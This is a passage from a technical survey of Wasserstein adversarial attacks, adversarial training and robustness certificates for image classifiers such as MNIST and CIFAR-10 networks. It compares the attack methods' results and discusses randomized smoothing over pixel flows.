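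The linear step is small enough to do by hand for a row of three pixels. Let the image be (0.6, 0.4, 0), the gradient of the loss (0, 1, 3), the ground cost the distance in pixels and the budget 0.6. Three moves raise the loss:

| Move | Gain per unit of mass | Cost per unit of mass | Gain per unit of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second pixel to third | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| First pixel to third | 3 | 2 | 1.5 |
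| First pixel to second | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The best use of the budget is to move all 0.4 from the second pixel to the third, which takes 0.4 of the budget and gains 0.8. The remaining 0.2 is enough to move 0.1 from the first pixel to the third, which gains another 0.3. The result is (0.5, 0, 0.5), with a total gain of 1.1.

Sorting moves like this is too slow for real images, so the attack uses bisection to find a penalty on transport, as dual projection does. In the example, the right penalty is 1.5. Moving mass from the second pixel to the third then has a net gain of 0.5 per unit. Moving mass from the first pixel to the third has a net gain of zero, the same as leaving it in place, so the penalty alone cannot determine that 0.1 should move. None of that mass would move at a slightly higher penalty, but a rounding error that makes the penalty slightly too low would move all 0.6 and produce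 an invalid image, with a transport cost of 1.6, far over budget.

*Stronger and Faster Wasserstein Adversarial Attacks* handles this by adding a small entropy term to the linear problem. The mass at each pixel is then divided among its destinations according to

$$\Pi_{ij}=x_i\,\frac{e^{(g_j-\psi C_{ij})/\gamma}}{\sum_k e^{(g_k-\psi C_{ik})/\gamma}}$$

where g is the gradient of the loss and γ is the weight of the entropy term. With γ at 0.001, the price in the example settles at about 1.5008. Five sixths of the first pixel's mass stays and one sixth, or 0.1, moves to the third pixel, as in the exact answer. The entropy term does much less damage here than in projected Sinkhorn. The number of bisection tests doesn't depend on γ, so γ can be small without slowing the attack.

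The new plan gets a weight of 2/(t + 1) at iteration t, so the image moves quickly at first and more slowly later. Each bisection test is two to three times faster than in dual projection, because there are no rows to sort.

*Conditional Gradient Methods* (2022), a monograph on Frank-Wolfe and related algorithms, gives another reason to use Frank-Wolfe in attacks under pixel-value limits. Projected attacks tend to reach the boundary of the norm ball very quickly, while Frank-Wolfe tends to stay inside it and so finds smaller changes. The MNIST check with a budget of 0.5 showed the same tendency mildly. Before the correction for pixels brighter than white, the average distance was 0.43 for Frank-Wolfe and 0.49 for dual projection.

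### Descent in the flow domain

One can also describe a change to an image by its flow, the net mass that crosses each border between neighbouring pixels, instead of by a transport plan. In the three-pixel example, 0.1 crosses from the first pixel to the second and 0.5 from the second to the third. The total, 0.6, equals the cost of the plan. If the ground cost counts horizontal and vertical steps, the smallest total flow that turns one image into another always equals their order-1 distance. Levine and Feizi use this theorem for their certificates.

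Wegel, Assion and colleagues (2021) used this description for an attack in *A Framework for Verification of Wasserstein Adversarial Robustness*. A 28-by-28 image has only 1,512 borders between neighbouring pixels, and the image is a linear function of the flows plus a constant, so the gradient with respect to the flows is easy to compute. In the example, the gradient with respect to the pixels is (0, 1, 3). Each unit of flow raises the loss by the difference between neighbouring entries, which is 1 across the first border and 2 across the second.

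The budget becomes a limit on the sum of the absolute flows. After each gradient step, the attacker finds the nearest set of flows that meets this limit and leaves no pixel negative, a convex problem that standard software can solve. Since flows are net amounts, mass moving both ways between two neighbours cancels out and uses no budget. Mass can still circulate around a block of pixels without changing the image, so the total flow sometimes exceeds the true Wasserstein distance. The images stay within the Wasserstein ball because the total flow is never less than that distance.

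In initial experiments with at most 30 iterations per attack, this method was about 160 times faster per image than projected Sinkhorn, and its perturbations were about 1.2 times larger. Wegel and colleagues say they have not yet evaluated it thoroughly. The difference in size is hard to interpret because a distance that counts steps can be up to 41% larger than the straight-line distance for the same change. The comparison doesn't include dual projection or Frank-Wolfe, which were already known to be much stronger than projected Sinkhorn. The method also doesn't cap pixel values, so some of its images may need pixels brighter than white.

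### Results on ordinarily trained networks

Wong and colleagues reduced the accuracy of an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network from 94.7% to 3% at a radius of 0.1. *Stronger and Faster Wasserstein Adversarial Attacks* reduced the same network's accuracy to 3.4% at a twentieth of that radius, 0.005. At 0.005, projected Sinkhorn left the accuracy at 85.7% with its original setting and 65.6% with the largest λ that ran without numerical failure.

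The table shows the percentage of images that each network still classified correctly. Without an attack, the figures were 98.9% for MNIST, about 95% for CIFAR-10 and 72% for ImageNet. "More entropy" means the original λ for MNIST and CIFAR-10, and a λ of 100,000 for ImageNet. "Less entropy" means a λ of 1,500 for MNIST, 10,000 for CIFAR-10 and 200,000 for ImageNet.

| Dataset and radius | Projected Sinkhorn, more entropy | Projected Sinkhorn, less entropy | Dual projection | Frank-Wolfe |
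|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 96.5 | 95.2 | 63.4 | 67.5 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 78.0 | 58.2 | 1.4 | 2.2 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.001 | 93.0 | 89.9 | 30.3 | 33.5 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.005 | 85.7 | 65.6 | 3.4 | 3.7 |
| ImageNet, 0.001 | 68.0 | 61.2 | 9.0 | 10.0 |
| ImageNet, 0.005 | 52.4 | 38.1 | 7.0 | 7.0 |

If anything, the comparison favors projected Sinkhorn. The figures for dual projection and Frank-Wolfe come from images given a final correction that brought every pixel into the valid range. There was no efficient way to do this for projected Sinkhorn, so its images could contain pixels outside that range. The ImageNet figures are less precise than the others because they come from only 100 images.

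An attack gives only an upper bound on a network's robust accuracy. At a radius of 0.005, the CIFAR-10 network classified 85.7% of images correctly under the original attack, but its true robust accuracy was at most 3.4%. The original attack's inaccurate projection accounted for nearly all of the apparent robustness.

As with CIFAR-10, the small radii on ImageNet still allow a lot of movement. If the 150,528 values of a photograph average 0.5, a radius of 0.001 allows about 75 units of brightness to move by one pixel.

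### Why the perturbations traced shapes

Wong and colleagues noticed that their perturbations reflected the shapes in the original images. *Stronger and Faster Wasserstein Adversarial Attacks* argues that the entropy term caused this, though it could easily be taken for a natural consequence of measuring changes by transport, or for a sign that the network is sensitive to outlines.

The row (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0) shows how this happens. When every pixel spreads some of its mass to its neighbours, the exchanges cancel in areas of even brightness. At an edge, more mass leaves the bright side than arrives from the dark side. The perturbation is therefore close to zero inside a shape and visible along its outline, much like a slight blur.

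The paper tested this explanation by varying the entropy term in the Frank-Wolfe attack. With γ at 0.001, the perturbations were sparse and did not follow the shapes in the image. With γ at 10, the outlines appeared. Dual projection, which has no entropy term, also produced sparse perturbations. This is good evidence that the outlines came mostly from the algorithm.

### Later uses and newer models

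The attack results above come from a small convolutional network for MNIST and residual networks for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, all from 2020 or earlier. They are useful for ranking the attacks but are weak evidence about current image models, which differ in size, architecture and training data. No published work appears to have tested image-transport attacks on models from 2025 or 2026.

Researchers kept using projected Sinkhorn after stronger attacks were available. *Reverse Engineering of Imperceptible Adversarial Image Perturbations* (2022) applied it to a subset of ImageNet, with a radius of 0.1 and 400 iterations, to test systems that try to recover the original image from an attacked one. These systems had been trained on attacks under pixel-value limits, and the transport attack was harder for them. *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples on Univariant Time Series Data* (2023) adapted projected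 gradient descent with a Wasserstein projection to time series.

More recent work under similar names has other goals. *Efficiently Attacking Memorization Scores* (2025) includes an attack based on the earth mover's distance between images, but it has no budget and searches for an image as far as possible from the original. It targets the memorization score, which estimates how much a model's prediction on a training example depends on having trained on that example. The attack in *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* has a Wasserstein budget, but uses it to move probability between whole images.

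## Training against pixel transport, and what it protects against

Adversarial training turns an attack into a defence by teaching the network the correct labels of attacked images. Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, write the goal as a maximization inside a minimization. With the image ball as the set of allowed changes, it becomes

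$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{z\in B(x,\epsilon)}\ \ell(z,y;\theta)\Big]$$

where θ stands for the network's weights, y is the correct label of the training image x, and B(x, ε) is the image ball of radius ε around x. For the inner problem, an attack searches each training image's ball for an image with a high loss. The training algorithm then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the images found. Because the weights keep changing, the attack has to run again each time an image comes up in training. *Wasserstein distributional adversarial training for deep neural networks* (2025) has a similar name but a different inner problem, in which the adversary chooses a data distribution from a distribution ball.

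No practical attack solves the inner problem exactly, so the network learns only from the images the attack finds. If the attack is weak, the network can learn to resist it while remaining vulnerable to other images in the same ball.

### The first defence and its collapse

Wong and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network against projected Sinkhorn. At radius 0.1, the network classified 76% of attacked images correctly, compared with 3% for an ordinarily trained network. Its clean accuracy (accuracy on unaltered images) was 80.7%, about 14 points below the ordinary network's.

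They also attacked a network trained to be certifiably robust to small changes in each pixel. Its accuracy fell only from 66% to 61%, which suggests that robustness to pixel-value changes partly carries over to transport. But projected Sinkhorn is a weak attack, so 61% is only an upper bound on the network's robust accuracy, which could be much lower.

*Improved Image Wasserstein Attacks and Defenses* attacked the transport-trained networks again, with larger steps that followed the full gradient. The table shows the percentage of images the networks still classified correctly. Its radii are again the printed ones multiplied by the number of pixels, with two possible readings for CIFAR-10. The printed radii are probably in the same unit as those of Wong and colleagues, because Hu, Swaminathan and colleagues state in *improved_wasserstein*, the paper's code repository, that they built on Wong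 and colleagues' code.

| Dataset and printed radius | Radius in pixels | Original attack | Stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 50 | 0.064 | 100 | 68 |
| MNIST, 100 | 0.128 | 94 | 39 |
| MNIST, 200 | 0.255 | 91 | 8 |
| CIFAR-10, 100 | 0.098 or 0.033 | 82 | 20 |
| CIFAR-10, 200 | 0.195 or 0.065 | 81 | 9 |
| CIFAR-10, 500 | 0.488 or 0.163 | 80 | 1 |

The CIFAR-10 network's accuracy at a radius of 0.1 was thus about 20% on the first reading and below 10% on the second, compared with the 76% that Wong and colleagues reported. The MNIST figures probably come from a subset of the test images, since 100% is higher than the network's clean accuracy of 97.3%.

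The exact attacks in *Stronger and Faster Wasserstein Adversarial Attacks* did even more damage on MNIST. At radius 0.1, the transport-trained network got 1.1% of images right, compared with 63.4% for a network with no adversarial training, so the defence had made the network more vulnerable. The paper's explanation is that the network overfitted to projected Sinkhorn, which is plausible because it had never trained on sparse changes like those of the exact attacks.

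On CIFAR-10, training with projected Sinkhorn raised accuracy at radius 0.005 from 3.4% to 41.2%. But the trained network still misclassified more than half of the images at that radius, even though training had used nominal radii from 0.01 to 0.38, all at least twice as large.

### Training with stronger attacks

*Stronger and Faster Wasserstein Adversarial Attacks* then trained new networks with its Frank-Wolfe attack, using a radius of 0.3 for MNIST and 0.005 for CIFAR-10. The table gives each network's lowest accuracy, in percent, under projected Sinkhorn, dual projection and Frank-Wolfe.

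| Dataset and radius | Ordinary training | Trained with projected Sinkhorn | Trained with Frank-Wolfe |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, no attack | 98.9 | 97.3 | 95.8 |
| MNIST, 0.1 | 63.4 | 1.1 | 92.5 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 1.4 | 0.6 | 80.2 |
| MNIST, 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 59.7 |
| CIFAR-10, no attack | 94.8 | 81.7 | 82.6 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.001 | 30.3 | 72.4 | 76.8 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.005 | 3.4 | 41.2 | 56.8 |

The MNIST network remains robust well beyond its training radius, and the new CIFAR-10 network is more accurate than the older one both with and without an attack. But training on MNIST collapsed at radii of 0.4 and 0.5.

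These accuracies are still only upper bounds, and one result from the same experiments shows how misleading a single attack can be. When the Frank-Wolfe attack's radius increased from 0.1 to 0.5, the Sinkhorn-trained MNIST network's accuracy rose from 4.8% to 39.6%. True robust accuracy can't rise with the radius, because the larger ball contains the smaller one. The rise came from the final correction that brings pixels back into the valid range. Before the correction, accuracy was below 1% at every radius.

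*Improved Image Wasserstein Attacks and Defenses* also trained new networks, using its own attack. Its MNIST network was 92.8% accurate on clean images. Under attack, accuracy was 81% at radius 0.128, 41% at 0.51, 14% at 1.02 and 1% at 2.04. The CIFAR-10 network's accuracy fell to 52% at a printed radius of 100 and 43% at 200, then stayed there up to 1,600. An attacker with eight times the budget should find more adversarial images, so the plateau more likely means that the attack had stopped making progress than that the network is robust at large radii.

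Subramanyam later used an attack based on unbalanced transport to cut that CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to zero and the MNIST network's to 4.7%. This shows that the networks are easy to fool with a somewhat different kind of transport. It doesn't show how robust they are within the original ball, because the attack's budget isn't comparable.

### Translation, rotation and blur

One argument for measuring changes by transport was that it should treat natural changes such as translation, rotation and blur as small. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Estimation in High Dimensions* (2022) applies the same argument to the distribution ball, where it works less well. If the ground cost between two images is a distance between pixel values, a shifted image is still as far from the original as that distance makes it.

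To test whether transport training protects against natural changes, *Improved Image Wasserstein Attacks and Defenses* applied fixed ones to the test images, with no attacker involved. The table compares its transport-trained networks with ordinary ones. Accuracies are in percent, and the cost is the average image Wasserstein distance in pixels. Translations are given as a share of the image's width, and blurs as the width of the blurring kernel in pixels.

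| Change | MNIST cost | MNIST ordinary | MNIST trained | CIFAR-10 cost | CIFAR-10 ordinary | CIFAR-10 trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 98.9 | 92.8 | 0 | 94.8 | 84.4 |
| Translation, 5% | 1.0 | 97.8 | 91.2 | 1.0 | 94.5 | 84.0 |
| Translation, 10% | 2.2 | 85.8 | 82.3 | 2.0 | 94.5 | 84.0 |
| Translation, 20% | 4.2 | 48.3 | 49.3 | 3.7 | 93.6 | 81.7 |
| Rotation, 5° | 0.5 | 98.5 | 91.0 | 0.8 | 91.6 | 82.8 |
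| Rotation, 10° | 0.8 | 97.7 | 88.7 | 1.6 | 86.6 | 81.3 |
| Rotation, 20° | 1.5 | 91.9 | 79.1 | 2.8 | 64.1 | 70.6 |
| Blur, width 3 | 0.3 | 98.6 | 88.0 | 0.8 | 35.1 | 69.5 |
| Blur, width 5 | 1.0 | 93.1 | 75.1 | 1.6 | 17.8 | 35.1 |
| Blur, width 7 | 1.6 | 62.4 | 58.4 | 2.2 | 15.4 | 24.7 |

The ordinary network did better than the transport-trained one in 13 of the 18 comparisons. The only clear gain from transport training was for blur on CIFAR-10, where accuracy at kernel width 3 nearly doubled, from 35.1% to 69.5%. On MNIST, the same training made blur more harmful. Translation barely reduced the ordinary network's accuracy on CIFAR-10, so there was almost nothing to gain.

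The results for rotation on CIFAR-10 are more mixed. A 20° rotation lowered the ordinary network's accuracy by 30.7 points and lowered the accuracy of the network trained against pixel transport by 13.8. But the trained network was 10.4 points less accurate on unrotated images, and it was more accurate than the ordinary network only at 20°, the largest angle.

Even the gain for blur may not come from the transport ball. The experiment compared the trained network only with an ordinary one, not with one trained against pixel-value changes, which also helps with blur. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) reports that adversarial training raised accuracy on blurred CIFAR-10 images from 72.7% to 82.1%, while clean accuracy fell from 96.3% to 87.3%. Their blurs were milder on average, so the sizes of the gains are not comparable.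 They explain that adversarial training makes a network rely less on fine detail, which blur destroys, and more on broad patterns of light and dark. As a result, the network did worse on images with fog or altered contrast, which disturb those patterns. Simply putting a filter that removes fine detail in front of a network raised accuracy on blurred images to 89.3%, with a clean accuracy of 92.4%.

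The gain may also come from the entropy term. The training attack still relies on Sinkhorn iterations, which tend to produce changes that look like a slight blur. The network may therefore have become robust to blur, in which case a more exact attack on the same ball could give a smaller gain. Nobody appears to have tested this.

### The mismatch of scale

A 5% translation, a shift of roughly one pixel, has a transport cost of about 1.0. At about that radius, the MNIST network's accuracy under attack was 14%. On CIFAR-10, the best accuracy under exact attacks is 56.8% at radius 0.005, which is about 1/200 of the translation's transport cost. The networks are robust only at radii far too small to include the natural changes that motivated the threat model.

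Shifting a photograph also pushes part of it out of the frame and fills the opposite edge with something else, which almost always changes the total brightness. The corrected definition of the Wasserstein ball excludes any image whose total brightness differs from the original's, whatever the radius. Shifting an MNIST digit usually leaves the total brightness unchanged because the image's borders are black.

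Training on tiny changes can protect against much larger ones, so the mismatch does not explain everything. Kireev and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks against very small pixel-value changes and tested them on 15 common corruptions, including noise, blur and weather effects, which change pixel values far more. With a limit of 1/255 of the pixel range, accuracy on corrupted images rose from 74.6% with ordinary training to 82.7%, while clean accuracy fell only from 95.1% to 93.3%. With the more usual limit of 8/255, accuracy on corrupted images was 73.8%, slightly worse than with ordinary training, because the stronger training reduced clean accuracy enough to cancel the gain. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, even the best adversarial training raised accuracy on corrupted images by less than one point.

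Transport training may have the same problem. It lowered the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy on clean images by 10.4 points, and a much smaller training radius might work better for natural changes such as shifts and rotations.

Accuracy under attack can also be much lower than accuracy on a fixed change. The MNIST network that scored 14% under attack at radius 1.02 classified 91.2% of the digits correctly after a 5% translation. The attacker picks the worst image in the ball, while a translated digit is only one of the images in it and is usually harmless.

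### Weak defences or too large a ball

*Improved Image Wasserstein Attacks and Defenses* offers two readings of its results. One is that the defences are too weak, and that robustness to natural changes should follow once training works at larger radii. This is sound in principle, because a network that is correct throughout a Wasserstein ball is correct on every translated image inside it. But it is unclear how to make training work at those radii. The reported training radii grow from 0.1 to 10. If those are in pixels, training had already gone beyond the Wasserstein distance of every translation in the test, and the network still failed under attack at much smaller radii.

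The other reading is that the ball allows too much. With a radius of 1.0, an attacker can shift a whole digit by one pixel, but can also redraw a tenth of its ink ten pixels away. That could be enough to close the top of a 4 and make it look like a 9, and no classifier should give both images the same label. This makes the second reading more convincing, at least for MNIST. If only translations and rotations matter, one can add translated and rotated images to the training data, according to the paper. A broad threat model is attractive because one need not know in advance which changes will occur.

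As a middle course, the paper suggests restricting the ball to smooth movements, in which mass follows a common pattern. It proposes limiting the variance of the displacements in the transport plan:

$$\sum_{i,j}\Pi_{ij}\,\lVert p_j-p_i\rVert^2-\Big\lVert\sum_{i,j}\Pi_{ij}\,(p_j-p_i)\Big\rVert^2$$

where p with a subscript is the position of a pixel. Shifting the whole image by one pixel gives 1 − 1 = 0. Moving a tenth of the mass by ten pixels in one direction has the same transport cost, but gives 10 − 1 = 9. A limit on the variance would therefore allow the shift and exclude the redrawn stroke.

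This constraint is not convex, however. A shift to the left and a shift to the right both have zero variance, but averaging the two plans sends half of the mass each way and gives a variance of 1. The projection and Frank-Wolfe methods both depend on such averages staying in the allowed set. The measure also suits translation better than other natural changes. In a rotation about the image's center of mass, the displacements average to zero, so nothing is subtracted and even a perfectly smooth rotation counts as highly variable. The paper also suggests a simpler approach, blurring the gradient before each attack step so that neighbouring pixels change together, but it tests neither idea.

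In *Efficient Certification of Spatial Robustness*, Ruoss, Baader and colleagues (2020) represent a deformation by giving each pixel a displacement vector. They limit the length of the vectors and, to enforce local smoothness, the difference between neighbouring ones. A translation always meets the second limit because all its vectors are equal. They obtained certificates for smooth deformations of this kind, but not for rotations. Even a small rotation moves pixels near the edge of the image a long way and requires larger differences between neighbours than their method can handle, so they recommend specialized certificates for rotations. Their threat model differs from transport because it resamples the image at displaced positions and does not split a pixel's mass among several destinations.

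## Certificates that hold for one image

Attacks give only an upper bound on robust accuracy. Certificates give a bound from the other side, which holds whatever attack anyone invents.

### Why pixel intervals fail

Many neural network verifiers work with intervals. The verifier records the lowest and highest value that an attacker could give each pixel. It uses these bounds to compute a range for every unit, layer by layer, up to the scores for each label. If the correct label's lowest possible score is higher than every other label's highest, the verifier certifies the image. This works well when the threat model limits the change to each pixel, because the pixels can then vary independently within their intervals.

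In the image ball, the intervals become far too wide. Mass that enters or leaves a pixel travels at least one pixel, so a radius ε on an image with total brightness M allows a single pixel to change by up to εM. For a digit with a total brightness of 100 and a radius of 0.1, that is ten times the range from black to white. Moving all the mass of a white pixel to a dark neighbour uses 0.01 of the 0.1 allowed. A black pixel ten pixels from the digit can also become white, since moving 1% of the mass by ten pixels uses the full 0.1.

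An attacker can make only a few such changes at once, but intervals describe each pixel separately and don't capture this limit. If every pixel can be anything from black to white, the verifier has to allow for a blank image and every other digit, so it can't certify anything. Wong and colleagues call this a fundamental obstacle. On a digit whose pixel values sum to 100, the radius would have to shrink to about 0.001 for the intervals to extend only 0.1 in each direction.

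The obstacle is specific to the intervals. Wong and colleagues also considered verifiers based on duality, which need to maximize a linear function over the ball, and derived a Sinkhorn-like algorithm for that step. But these verifiers must also bound the outputs of the network's ReLU units, which output zero for a negative input and pass a positive input on unchanged. To do this efficiently, they need a range for each unit's input, which they get from the pixel intervals.

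### From transport to flows

Levine and Feizi avoided intervals by describing images in the flow domain, where the Wasserstein distance becomes a plain sum of absolute values. This is easiest to see for a single row of pixels. The net mass that must cross the border after pixel i, to turn a row x into a row x′, is the difference between their running totals:

$$\delta_i=\sum_{j\le i}x_j-\sum_{j\le i}x'_j$$

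Any row can therefore be written as the flows that produce it from a fixed reference row. If the reference row has all its mass on the first pixel, the row (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0) has flows (0.5, 0, 0). Shifting that row one pixel to the right changes the flows to (1, 0.5, 0). The differences between the two lists of flows add up to 1, which is the Wasserstein distance between the two rows.

In two dimensions, mass can cross vertical and horizontal borders. Applying a set of flows δ to an image x gives

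$$\Delta(x,\delta)_{i,j}=x_{i,j}+\delta^{\downarrow}_{i-1,j}-\delta^{\downarrow}_{i,j}+\delta^{\rightarrow}_{i,j-1}-\delta^{\rightarrow}_{i,j}$$

where the arrows mark downward and rightward flow out of the pixel in row i and column j, and nothing crosses the edge of the image. Because mass can now circulate without changing the image, the flows between two images are no longer unique, and Levine and Feizi's lemma takes the smallest total:

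$$W_1(x,x')=\min_{\delta:\ \Delta(x,\delta)=x'}\ \lVert\delta\rVert_1$$

Here the ground cost counts horizontal and vertical steps. Moving a unit of mass three pixels across and two down costs 5, the same as five moves between neighbouring pixels, so any transport plan can be broken into flows between neighbours without raising its cost. Haibin Ling and Kazunori Okada proved in 2007 that these flows give the exact distance. Levine and Feizi rewrote this result using one signed number for the flow across each border between pixels.

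### Voting on noisy copies

Randomized smoothing runs a network on many noisy copies of an image and returns the most common label. Two similar images produce similar collections of noisy copies, so the label counts for the two images cannot differ much.

Levine and Feizi add the noise to the flows. Across every border they send a random amount of mass, drawn independently from a Laplace distribution with standard deviation σ. The density of this distribution at t is proportional to

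$$e^{-\sqrt2\,|t|/\sigma}$$

so shifting its center by an amount a changes the density at any point by a factor of at most e to the power √2|a|/σ. Over many independent borders these factors multiply, which means that the shifts add up. If flows totalling ρ turn one image into another, each label's share of the vote can therefore rise or fall by a factor of at most e to the power √2ρ/σ.

In the worst case, the leading label's share falls by this factor and a rival's share rises by it. That gives the theorem. If label i is in the lead and

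$$\bar f_i(x)\ \ge\ e^{2\sqrt2\,\rho/\sigma}\ \max_{k\ne i}\bar f_k(x)$$

where f with a bar is a label's share of the vote, then no label overtakes i on any image within distance ρ of x. It doesn't matter that flows are not unique in two dimensions. The proof needs just one set of flows with total ρ between the two images, and the lemma supplies it. The density bound itself comes from earlier work by Mathias Lecuyer and colleagues on ordinary sums of absolute changes.

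The noise is very heavy even though the radii are small. For a digit with a total brightness of 100 and σ = 0.01, the random flow across each border has a standard deviation of one white pixel. Most pixels have four borders, so their values vary with a standard deviation of 2, twice the range from black to white, and many pixels in the noisy copies are negative or brighter than white. Levine and Feizi trained their network on such copies, and it still classified about 95% of them correctly.

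### Computing a radius

The theorem measures distance in steps, so to cover a straight-line radius, one certifies a step radius √2 times as large. Levine and Feizi also assume that all the votes against the leading label go to one rival, so that they only need to estimate one share. With p as a lower bound on the leading label's share, the certified straight-line radius becomes

$$\rho_2=\frac{\sigma}{4}\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

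With σ = 0.01 and p = 0.99, the radius is 0.0025 × ln 99, or about 0.0115.

Levine and Feizi estimate the true share because it can't be computed exactly. They use 1,000 noisy copies to guess the leading label, then 10,000 new ones to find a lower bound on that label's share at 95% confidence. The finite number of copies limits the radius even when every copy gets the same label. In that case, the lower bound is about 0.9997, and the radius for σ = 0.01 is about 0.020. Using ten times as many copies would add less than 0.006 to the radius.

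The table lists their results for several noise levels, along with the radius a unanimous vote would give. The median certified radius is the largest radius at which at least half of the test images have a certificate for the correct label.

| Dataset | Noise σ | Accuracy of the vote, % | Median certified radius | Radius for a unanimous vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.005 | 98.7 | 0.0101 | 0.0101 |
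| MNIST | 0.01 | 98.0 | 0.0132 | 0.0203 |
| MNIST | 0.02 | 94.0 | 0.0095 | 0.0406 |
| MNIST | 0.05 | 74.2 | 0 | 0.101 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.00005 | 87.0 | 0.000101 | 0.000101 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.0001 | 83.4 | 0.000179 | 0.000203 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.0002 | 77.6 | 0.000223 | 0.000406 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.0005 | 68.8 | 0.000209 | 0.00101 |

At the lowest noise level on each dataset, the median equals the limit, so the vote was unanimous or very nearly unanimous for at least half of the images. More noise raises the limit but makes the vote less unanimous. Compared with an ordinary network, the best compromise lowers accuracy by less than one percentage point on MNIST and by about 17 points on CIFAR-10.

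The best median radius on MNIST is 59 times the best one on CIFAR-10, but most of that difference comes from measuring the budget as a share of total brightness. On a digit with a total brightness of 100, a radius of 0.0132 covers moving 1.3 units of brightness by one pixel. On a CIFAR-10 image whose values average one half, a radius of 0.000223 covers moving about 0.34 units by one pixel, roughly a quarter as much.

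For colour images, the noise moves mass only within each channel, and the certificates don't cover changes to a channel's total.

### A larger radius from the same votes

The condition that Levine and Feizi use is stricter than it has to be. It lets the leading label's share fall by the full factor while the other labels' shares rise by the full factor, although the shares must always add up to 1. One can instead follow only the votes against the leading label. Their combined share is at most 1 − p on the original image, so on the altered image it is at most 1 − p times e to the power √2ρ/σ. As long as this stays at or below one half, no other label can overtake the leading one. Solving for the radius and converting to straight-line distance gives

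$$\rho_2=\frac{\sigma}{2}\,\ln\frac{1}{2(1-p)}$$

For σ = 0.01 and p = 0.99, the new radius is about 0.0196 instead of 0.0115, and it is larger for every p above one half. Both formulas depend only on σ and p, so the published medians can be converted without new samples or changes to the network. At the noise levels that gave the best results, the median would rise from 0.0132 to about 0.023 on MNIST and from 0.000223 to about 0.00038 on CIFAR-10. The published radii are therefore small partly because of the algebra rather than the classifier.

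### Noise on flows compared with noise on pixels

A simpler method would add independent Laplace noise to each pixel. The total absolute change in the pixels' shares of mass is at most twice the transport cost, so a certificate for pixel changes can be converted into one for transport. For the same noise level and the same vote, the converted radius is smaller by a factor of √2.

The measured difference was larger. On MNIST, the best median radius with pixel noise was 0.0062, less than half the 0.0132 achieved with flow noise. At σ = 0.02, the medians were 0.0030 with pixel noise and 0.0095 with flow noise. At that noise level, the network also classified 79.7% of single noisy copies correctly with flow noise, compared with 67.1% with pixel noise.

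Levine and Feizi explain this with the total brightness of a square patch, which for a digit could indicate whether a stroke passes through. If the patch is k pixels wide, independent pixel noise adds k² random terms to its total, so the variance is k²σ². Flow noise only moves mass between neighbouring pixels, so flows inside the patch cancel out of its total. Only flows across the 4k pixel borders at its edge contribute, so the variance is 4kσ², which grows with the patch's perimeter instead of its area.

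Over a patch 14 pixels wide, the summed noise has variance 196σ² with independent pixel noise and 56σ² with flow noise. For a single pixel, the variances are σ² and 4σ², so flow noise disturbs fine detail more. The two are equal at a width of four pixels. Flow noise therefore suits digits, whose labels depend on strokes and their positions, but the argument for it would be weaker for a task that depends on fine texture.

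### How far the proof lies below the attacks

Levine and Feizi also attacked their MNIST classifier with projected Sinkhorn. The classifier returns the most common label among the noisy copies of an image. That label changes in jumps, so it has no useful gradient. They therefore used the gradient of the network's average scores over 128 noisy copies, then checked each attacked image with the full 10,000. The median radius at which the attack succeeded was about a hundred times the median certified radius.

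There is good evidence that this gap comes from both a loose certificate and a weak attack. The attack settings alone account for much of it. Levine and Feizi kept the settings of Wong and colleagues, whose search on MNIST starts at a radius of 0.3 and increases from there. The search could not record a successful attack at a smaller radius, so the gap would have been at least 23-fold even if every attack had succeeded at 0.3.

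The recorded figure is also the radius of the ball searched, not the distance of the image found. *Stronger and Faster Wasserstein Adversarial Attacks* checked projected Sinkhorn's images and found an average distance of 0.11 when the radius was 0.5. If the same proportion held here, the hundredfold gap would be closer to twentyfold, and using the larger radius from the same votes would reduce it further, to about thirteenfold. These are rough estimates, because that check did not involve a smoothed classifier.

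Stronger attacks would probably narrow the gap further. The attack in *Improved Image Wasserstein Attacks and Defenses* reduced the average radius needed to fool an ordinary MNIST network by a factor of 3.3. However, the defended networks that these two papers attacked were trained adversarially, so their results don't give a new figure for the smoothed classifier. That classifier is worth re-testing, especially with a search that starts near the certified radius.

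The comparison with other defences also needs to be re-tested with stronger attacks. Under projected Sinkhorn, the smoothed MNIST classifier did better than an ordinary network, a network that first rounds every pixel to black or white, and a network certified against small changes in each pixel. Wong and colleagues' adversarially trained network did better than the smoothed classifier on CIFAR-10, and at large radii on MNIST. But that network's accuracy collapsed under stronger attacks, so it may well have done better only because projected Sinkhorn is a weak attack. The certificates don't depend on which attack is used, since no attack can succeed inside a correctly certified radius.

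### Verifying an existing network

Smoothing certifies a vote, not the network that casts it. Wegel and colleagues use the flow domain to verify the network directly. If R is the reference image and A is the matrix that turns flows into changes in pixels, an image is R + Aδ. A network whose first layer multiplies the pixels by weights W and adds biases b can then take flows as its input instead, with a new first layer:

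$$\tilde W=WA,\qquad \tilde b=WR+b$$

Everything after the first layer stays the same. The image ball becomes a limit on the sum of absolute changes to the inputs, which existing verifiers can handle.

This also shows how to avoid the failure of pixel intervals. One unit of flow from a pixel to its neighbour changes a first-layer neuron by the difference between the weights on those two pixels, so a budget of ρ changes the neuron by at most ρ times the largest difference between neighbouring weights. For example, suppose a neuron adds up the mass in the left half of a 28-by-28 image. Neighbouring weights differ only along the middle, where the difference is 1, so a budget of 0.1 changes the sum by at most 0.1. If the verifier instead let every pixel of a digit with a total brightness of 100 range from black to white, it would have to allow sums from 0 to 3.92, although the whole image has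 mass 1.

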